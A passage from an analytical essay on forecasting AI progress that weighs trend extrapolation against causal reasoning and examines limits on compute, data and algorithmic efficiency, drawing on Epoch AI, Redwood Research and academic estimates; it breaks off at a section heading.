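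Alexander picked these cases, along with a failed attempt to fit a sigmoid to METR's data, for a mock "Hall Of Fame", so we can't tell from them how often such forecasts fail. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a more systematic test with a similar result. In that 2021 test on six energy technologies, both the experts and the statistical models expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

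Simply extending a past trend can also fail. Spain's economy grew by more than 3% a year on average in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. A forecaster who extended that trend in 2009 would have expected the economy to be at least a third larger ten years later, but output didn't return to its 2008 level until about 2017.

The most famous failure involved a much longer record. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

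N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, like the curve for the Royal Navy's warships. It reaches infinity late in 2026, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until then. The population estimates deviated from the curve by only about 7%. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the uncertainty as of 1960 at five and a half years, but named an exact day, 13 November 2026, which would be von Foerster's 115th birthday. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine read the prediction as a dramatic warning about population growth and not as something von Foerster literally believed.

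By Lindy's law, von Foerster's pattern of population growth, which had lasted 1,960 years, had a 97% chance of lasting the remaining 66. It ended almost at once. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, and that von Foerster's picture stopped being correct just as he presented it. His formula gives a world population of 27 billion for 2020, but the population is now about 8.3 billion.

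A forecaster who watched only the size of the population would have had no warning until about thirty years after its growth rate began to fall. The curve implied growth of 1.6% a year in 1964, but the real rate was about 2.2%, so the population was running ahead of the curve when its growth began to slow. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell behind the curve around 1993 according to the historian Alan MacEachern (cited in UA.News, *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026), while the mathematician Brad Willms has it still ahead in 1994 (*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*).

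Von Foerster and his colleagues had a causal explanation for their curve. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so a larger population grows more slowly. Von Foerster's group supposed that, because people communicate and cooperate, a larger human population would grow faster, at a rate almost proportional to its size. They concluded that technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations and would do so for at least three more. They were broadly right about food, but people started having fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the reduction they thought governments would have to bring about. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall says they mistook a passing demographic pattern for a universal law.

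### Whether to trust the curve or the cause

Forecasters disagree about what to do when a trend shows no sign of slowing but nobody can see what will keep it going. The researcher Lizka Vaintrob argues that they should still give the trend substantial weight. She says that people can usually name only some of the drivers of progress, and that these often depend on something more general, such as the incentive to find another method when one stops working. It is also hard to imagine methods that nobody has invented yet. Someone who lists the known drivers and asks how each could run out will therefore tend to exaggerate the obstacles. She adds that people who expected a trend to continue have often been right even when their explanation of it was wrong.

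Telecommunications fits this description well. An engineer who studied the limits of the telegraph could have made a sound argument that progress would stop, but would have missed the telephone cable and optical fibre. Chess programs also improved steadily through the late 1980s and 1990s, when funding and enthusiasm for AI had collapsed. But there is no obvious reason why each new method should arrive just in time to keep a curve exponential, so a trend made up of successive S-curves could have long flat stretches. Vaintrob claims only that extending the curve is a useful correction to stories about bottlenecks, not that the curve will be exact. Her critics ask how often this has worked and for which kinds of trend, and one of their counterexamples is Spain's economy.

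Gregory Lewis, replying in the same debate, agrees that almost every trend is ultimately an S-curve but thinks the turning point is extremely hard to identify beforehand. An early sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so small differences in how an analyst fits the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. The same data could fit a scaling trend that stops now or one that continues until data centres use the whole output of a star. Without strong prior beliefs, a forecaster will also overreact to each new point above or below the line. This supports Vaintrob against people who claim to see the end of a trend in the data. It doesn't show that the trend will continue, because in Lewis's account the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs, which need a basis of their own.

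A harsher objection is that a trend proves nothing about the future unless we know its cause. The physicist David Deutsch argues that predicting a statistical trend will continue, without explaining what produces it, isn't a scientific theory. One critic applies this argument to the revenue of the AI company Anthropic, which rose from $100 million a year in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. If revenue kept growing 300-fold every three years, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times today's world output. But world output has its own trend of 3% to 4% growth a year. Both trends can't continue, and the charts alone don't show which one will end.

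This argument works against anyone who extends a curve indefinitely. It is less effective against Lindy's law, which would give the revenue trend only even odds of lasting another three years, or against Farmer and Lafond's random walk, whose error margins soon become very wide. The claim that extrapolation without a known cause is worthless also conflicts with Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which were informative even though they used no information about why any particular cost was falling. Knowing a trend's cause doesn't guarantee a good forecast either, as von Foerster's curve shows.

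The hindcasts do, however, have a hidden cause in them. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data. If x = A · e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

y = B · A^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = wg. As long as production grows at a steady rate g, nobody can tell from the data whether costs fall because time passes or because manufacturers learn by producing more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws nearly always err in the same direction and by similar amounts. They would come apart only if production suddenly sped up or stalled, and Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of that to test. The good record of plain extrapolation therefore comes from technologies whose inputs kept growing. It is a reason to extend AI trends while compute, data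 and research effort keep growing at their old rates, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens to a trend when they don't.

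## Whether growth in computing power can continue

Compute is the input to AI progress whose future growth is easiest to check, because it requires chips, electricity, buildings and money, and forecasters can estimate the supply of each.

### What has driven the growth

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, and recommends a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a baseline forecast. Training compute for the largest models grew faster than that until about 2018 and has since grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The latter figure drops to 3.3 if the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time.

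Assuming fourfold annual growth has predicted training compute well. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it had identified. In 2022, Epoch AI had assumed a return to slower growth and projected about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for 2025, a sixth of its estimate for Grok 4.

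The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how much performance a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers leading systems from 2019 to 2025, found that their hardware cost rose 1.9 times a year. The number of chips rose 1.6 times and performance per chip another 1.6 times, so performance per dollar rose about 1.35 times. The largest language models' training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together,

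1.9 × 1.35 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6

On a logarithmic scale, hardware spending accounts for half of this growth, and better price-performance and longer runs account for about a quarter each. But longer runs also cost more, because they tie up the hardware for longer. Including this, the cost of a run rises about 2.7 times a year (1.9 × 1.4) and accounts for three quarters of the growth. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives nearly the same figures: spending up 2.6 times a year and performance per dollar up 1.35 times, or 3.5 times overall. The gap between this and 4 to 5 times may come from lower-precision arithmetic, since Nvidia's H100 chip does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. It may also just reflect different periods and samples.

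Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to compute growth first. A developer that trains for a year is stuck with the algorithms it started with, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on run length at about nine months, which the largest runs would reach around 2027 on the current trend. Compute growth would then fall from 3.6 to 2.6 times a year, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

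### How long spending can keep rising

Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 2.6 times a year, it will reach an amount X after

t = ln(X / $0.5 billion) / ln 2.6

years. It would pass $40 billion early in 2030. That is what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, at the rate for the third quarter of 2026 given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A year later it would pass $105 billion, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). In 2033 it would exceed the $777 billion that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, are investing in buildings and equipment in 2026. In 2038 it would exceed today's entire world output.

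But the largest training run is only a small part of a developer's compute bill. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute alone in 2025. If the whole bill is ten times the cost of the largest run, each of those dates comes 2.4 years earlier, and by late 2030 one company's bill would equal the 2026 investment of all the hyperscalers combined. The economy is therefore large enough for the trend to continue for another three or four years, but not for much of the 2030s unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

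Financial analysts expect a much earlier slowdown. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion until 2030. If investment instead kept growing 70% a year, it would reach $6.5 trillion in 2030, about 5% of world output. The flat forecast is weak evidence of a plateau, because analysts have recently underestimated this spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The International Energy Agency similarly underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. Still, 5% of world output would be an extraordinary sum to spend on one technology.

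### Power and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, written in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to find the physical limits. Fourfold yearly growth leads to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, or 10,000 times GPT-4. The researchers estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow:

- power: 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP
- chips: 10^29 to 5 × 10^30
- data: 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32
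- latency, the delay as each step of training waits for the one before: 3 × 10^30 to 10^32

They concluded that 2 × 10^29 was probably feasible and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

For power, they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for 16,000 H100s. The 2030 training run would be 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to be 4 times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and the run to last 3 times as long, which would spread out the demand. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. They projected that American data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, with 60 of those going to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

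This now looks too cautious. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it meets that forecast, it will have at least as much power in 2027 as the largest company could have in 2030 under the analysis. AI worldwide was already drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

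Getting that much power in one place is harder. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, and when Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300. Developers have responded by spreading their computing across several sites. One of Anthropic's current projects uses five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts, each from a company that already controlled scarce land with access to power. Single sites are also growing quickly, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year.

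For chips, the central estimate was that a training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips they sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to the October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the total sold to date grew at that rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 2 billion H100s by the end of 2030, and the training run would need a twentieth of them.

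The growth rate has already fallen from roughly 6 times a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, appear in the sales figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the shortage in 2025 was in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. Memory now makes up 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Processor factories could become the next limit. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that AI used about 15% of their capacity, which would leave fewer than three doublings before further growth depends on new factories. However, the total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

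### Construction time and investors

Growth in computing power could slow even if no resource runs out. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025, Epoch AI) argues that larger projects have longer lead times, meaning the time from the first decision to a working product. When compute grows 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 18 months. Suppose that each tenfold increase also adds a year to the lead time. If companies keep starting projects at the old intervals, each tenfold increase will arrive 30 months after the previous one, and growth will fall to about 2.5 times a year.

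Companies could avoid this by starting earlier, but they would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing what the previous system earned. Second and Ho instead expect investors to proceed in smaller steps, funding each expansion only after the last has shown a return.

So far, investors have been bolder than that. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. Most of the debt has a guarantor. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last.

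The analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for projects of this size. But Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the typical cost of a large AI data centre, this would cost about $760 billion. One successful deal doesn't show that suppliers can guarantee twenty more.

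The hyperscalers are also running out of their own cash. Their investment has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, so investment was on course to exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on outside investors, who can withdraw funding faster than companies can cancel data centres.

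### What "training compute" now measures

The training compute series counts only the final run that produces a model. That was a reasonable measure of a developer's effort when nearly all of that run was pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour afterwards, then used about a hundredth as much compute.

Around September 2024, developers learned to use much more compute in post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

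This is probably why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more compute for each one and more training problems, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Other developers often made the same choice. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

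Developers can't repeat this saving for long. By one estimate, they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take nearly as much additional compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Redwood Research identifies the supply of environments, the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs, as a possible obstacle.

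Most compute goes to things other than final training runs. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, and its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion in the year that its final training run shrank. Running the models also takes a growing amount of compute, and chip makers are adapting to this. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. Some uses are also hard to classify. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it isn't clear whether the compute used to train the large model belongs in the small one's total.

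Compute may still be driving progress even if final training runs stop getting larger, and training runs may not be growing as fast as data centres. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025. The fourfold-to-fivefold trend is well established up to 2024, but evidence for the last two years comes mostly from data on chips, power and money.

### Slowdown or growth before 2030

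The best case for a slowdown is that the fastest-growing quantities depend on slower ones. These are Epoch AI's estimates, including the figures above:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, to 2024 | 4 to 5 times |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | 4 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, since 2023 | 4 times |
| Computing power of new AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
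| Hyperscalers' investment | 1.7 times |
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 1.23 times |

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its output. They had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5 times a year, as chip sales now do, they will have all of it by mid-2029. After that, fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy.

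Compute would still grow if investment followed the analysts' flat forecast. Assuming chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and nobody retires old ones, the world's stock of AI compute would roughly double in 2027 and grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 2030. Redwood Research expects compute growth to slow by around 2029, and thinks AI progress might not slow until two or three years later.

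Computing power seems likely to keep growing at its past rate until 2028, leaving aside voluntary pauses by laboratories, but not through 2030. The leading developers still have room to take a larger share of the world's chips, and their revenue has lately grown faster than their spending on compute. Lenders have already committed money for sites that will open over the next two years. Power, which was expected to be the first limit on growth, has been less of an obstacle than the 2024 analysis assumed.

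A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Developers would reach that size in late 2029 if training compute grew fourfold a year, and in early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. If spending and run length stopped growing and only price-performance improved, they would reach it in about 2045.

Investment plans will be the earliest sign of which path compute is on. Growth of 70% a year would take the hyperscalers' investment to $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.2 trillion in 2028, while the analysts expect $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion. Chip sales should speed up once Nvidia starts recording revenue from Rubin; if they don't, the recent dip was probably more than a lull between chip generations. Other warning signs would be OpenAI and Anthropic taking over most of the world's AI compute without total production accelerating, or lenders charging much more than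 8.5% for debt that no supplier guarantees. Longer delays between the announcement and opening of the largest sites would support Second and Ho's argument.

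## Whether data and algorithmic progress can continue

Extra computing power only helps if developers have data to train on, and it achieves more with better algorithms. Forecasts based on effective compute usually assume that data and algorithms will both keep improving as they have before. Data has the more obvious limit, because people have written a finite amount of text.

### The stock of public text

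Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put online and when AI training would use it all. The figures here come from their 2024 revision. They count text in tokens, the short pieces into which a language model splits it. An English token is about 0.8 words. Google's index held about 250 billion web pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes:

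250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The median estimate of the stock of web text was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text seemed good enough to train on, but developers can train on the same text several times, which is worth about as much as having three to five times more of it. Together, these adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

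The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate they would reach the whole stock in

ln(400/10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

or around 2028. That is also the median forecast of Villalobos and colleagues, who gave a range of 2026 to 2032. A model trained on the whole stock would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. Developers would reach that in late 2028 if training compute grew fourfold a year, but only in mid-2030 if it grew 2.5-fold, so a slowdown in compute would postpone the data limit. A preference for smaller models would bring it forward. Small models are cheaper to run, and developers make up for their size by training them on more text.

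The data shortage sets in gradually, because good text runs out before mediocre text does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds that limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs.

### Data that developers make or buy

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to look for substitutes, and they have. One is synthetic data, which AI models write or rewrite to train other models. Another is tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to write out a good solution if a program can check whether the model's own solution works. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate their work. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software systems into practice tasks.

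Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks, and that the data supplier Surge AI has had more than $1 billion in revenue.

These substitutes replace the old data trend, even though AI abilities have kept improving. For over a decade, developers could collect more text at little cost whenever they had the compute to use it, and forecasters could measure the growth in tokens. The new supply depends on money, experts' time and the ability to check answers. There is no long record of its growth, and the old rate of 2.4 times a year is no guide to how fast it will expand. Forethought thinks that the shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it, so progress continued at the same rate.

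Whether that can continue depends partly on what happens when training data becomes as good as the best human work. Filtering removes bad text and experts add good examples, but both rely on skills that people already have. Forethought calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling". To get past it, developers have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects the ceiling to slow progress once but not stop it, because hard problems are often easier to set and check than to solve. It also concedes that data in many areas has been getting close to the ceiling, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

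A more immediate problem is that training on checkable tasks still improves other abilities only to a limited extent, so developers may need new data for each kind of work. Steady progress in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence that AI will improve as steadily at work whose results are hard to check.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Better data also raises measured algorithmic efficiency, because the measure doesn't separate data from algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of the gain.

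Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of seven public model designs and seven public text collections, all dating from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so improvement from better text also draws on a finite stock. Large models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

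Other researchers estimate efficiency from data on released models, and their figures vary much more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to cover more recent models. They assume that

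S = k · ln F + b

where S is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can match last year's ability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, the researchers compared models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had three families of four models each, called Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so

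e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k has a large effect on the estimated gain. The estimate is about 4 times a year with the Llama 2 family alone and about 20 times a year with Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each level of ability, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold drop the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

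Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the method was unreliable because its results ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. He also suspected that two inefficient models were driving the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that point. Their forecasts for the next year were similar, with Shah expecting roughly a 13-fold reduction in the compute needed for one benchmark score.

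The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's includes later improvements in post-training. Scher also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can match an existing ability with less compute. Catching up is easier because these developers know the ability is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the BERT language model with 3% of its training compute, but it depended on BERT having already been trained. A forecaster who multiplies the compute of the largest training runs by a catch-up rate of 16 to 60 will therefore greatly overestimate the abilities of the leading models. Catch-up could slow down if developers keep more of their methods secret, as *Two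 AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.

Even the threefold estimate may be too high, because it relies on the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can distort the estimated benefit of more data. Controlled experiments find a much larger benefit, so less of the improvement can be attributed to algorithms. Whitfill's initial estimate is that the logarithmic growth rate was overstated about ninefold, which would reduce the gain from 3 times a year to 1.13 times.

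Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency, including gains from post-training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain some of this gap.

### Gains that grow with scale

Another explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the tested improvements since the older LSTM design reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the factor of 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings.

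The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was different. Its advantage over an LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

- replacing LSTMs with transformers: 352-fold
- dividing compute better between model size and data: 3.7-fold
- all other improvements: 2.6-fold

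The product is about 3,360, or an average of 2.1 times a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors account for 88% of it. This doesn't contradict Patel and Han's finding about data, because their comparison began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

The effect follows from the scaling laws. If the loss falls as C^(−b₁) with the old design and as C^(−b₂) with the new one, the new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of

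f(C) = constant · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

When b₂ is larger than b₁, the saving grows with compute. If b₁/b₂ were 0.65 and compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, measured efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year even if nobody invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues find about the same growth when they compare a series of ever larger transformers with LSTMs, but no growth when they compare the same series with an ordinary transformer.

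Many estimates of algorithmic progress therefore include gains that came from using more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. This method does not work if the benefit of the technology depends on the amount of capital.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the experiments were small. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns models trained with about 10^22. In the researchers' sensitivity tests, the two large improvements still accounted for most of the gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved in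 the following years without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

### Whether algorithms have a trend of their own

Developers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research to work out what this means for METR's time horizon. They write A for algorithmic efficiency and E for the compute that developers use for experiments. The yearly growth rate of A is

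A′/A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ describes how much more experiments speed up progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Suppose that E grows at a steady rate g. (All growth rates in this derivation are logarithmic, so fourfold yearly growth means that g is ln 4.) Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that the growth rate A′/A itself changes at the rate

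λ · g − β · (A′/A)

If algorithms are improving slowly, this is positive and progress speeds up. If they are improving quickly, ideas become harder to find faster than experiments can make up for it, and progress slows down. It settles where the two terms are equal:

A′/A = (λ/β) · g

In the long run, then, algorithms improve λ/β times as fast as the compute for experiments grows, and their progress slows toward zero if that compute stops growing.

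The next step is to connect this to the time horizon, Y. Suppose that Y follows a power law in effective compute, with C as the training compute:

Y = a · (A · C)^γ

The growth rate of Y is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C. If training compute also grows at the rate g,

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

so if the growth of compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues don't simply assume the power law. They start with any smooth relation between effective compute and the time horizon, and point out that both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Given the research equation, this is only possible if γ was constant over that period.

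They estimate γ at 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. The table applies these values to different rates of compute growth.

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.7 times | 206 days |
| 3 times | 2.8 times | 260 days |
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 413 days |
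| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 705 days |

The top row almost exactly matches the 207-day doubling time METR measured. The bottom row is roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only the price of compute fell. In that case, a forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving at their old pace would expect a doubling time of about 324 days, less than half the bottom row's figure.

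### How much evidence there is for the link

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how the larger models divided their compute between model size and data. The gains flattened slightly for the largest models. If this flattening is real, a compute slowdown would cause longer delays than those in the table.

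The experiment supports the link between training compute and the time horizon, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. The historical data don't show this either, because compute grew so steadily from 2018 to 2025 that algorithms improving at a fixed rate, independent of compute, would have produced the same curve. Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law for the same reason.

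The recent acceleration is harder to fit into the model because growth in compute alone doesn't explain it. METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 would require compute to grow about 25-fold a year, whereas OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold. Reinforcement learning may have given algorithms a one-time boost, which would fit the model as a temporary departure from the long-run rate.

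The model also assumes that experiments are the only input to research, which excludes self-accelerating software progress, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecast applies only until such progress begins. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference. If the number of researchers keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

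Gundlach's experiments and the research equation both suggest, for different reasons, that algorithmic progress is linked to compute growth. It is therefore unsafe to assume that algorithms would keep improving at full speed through a compute slowdown. Whether the two would slow in exact proportion is much less certain.

### The effect of OpenAI's spending plans

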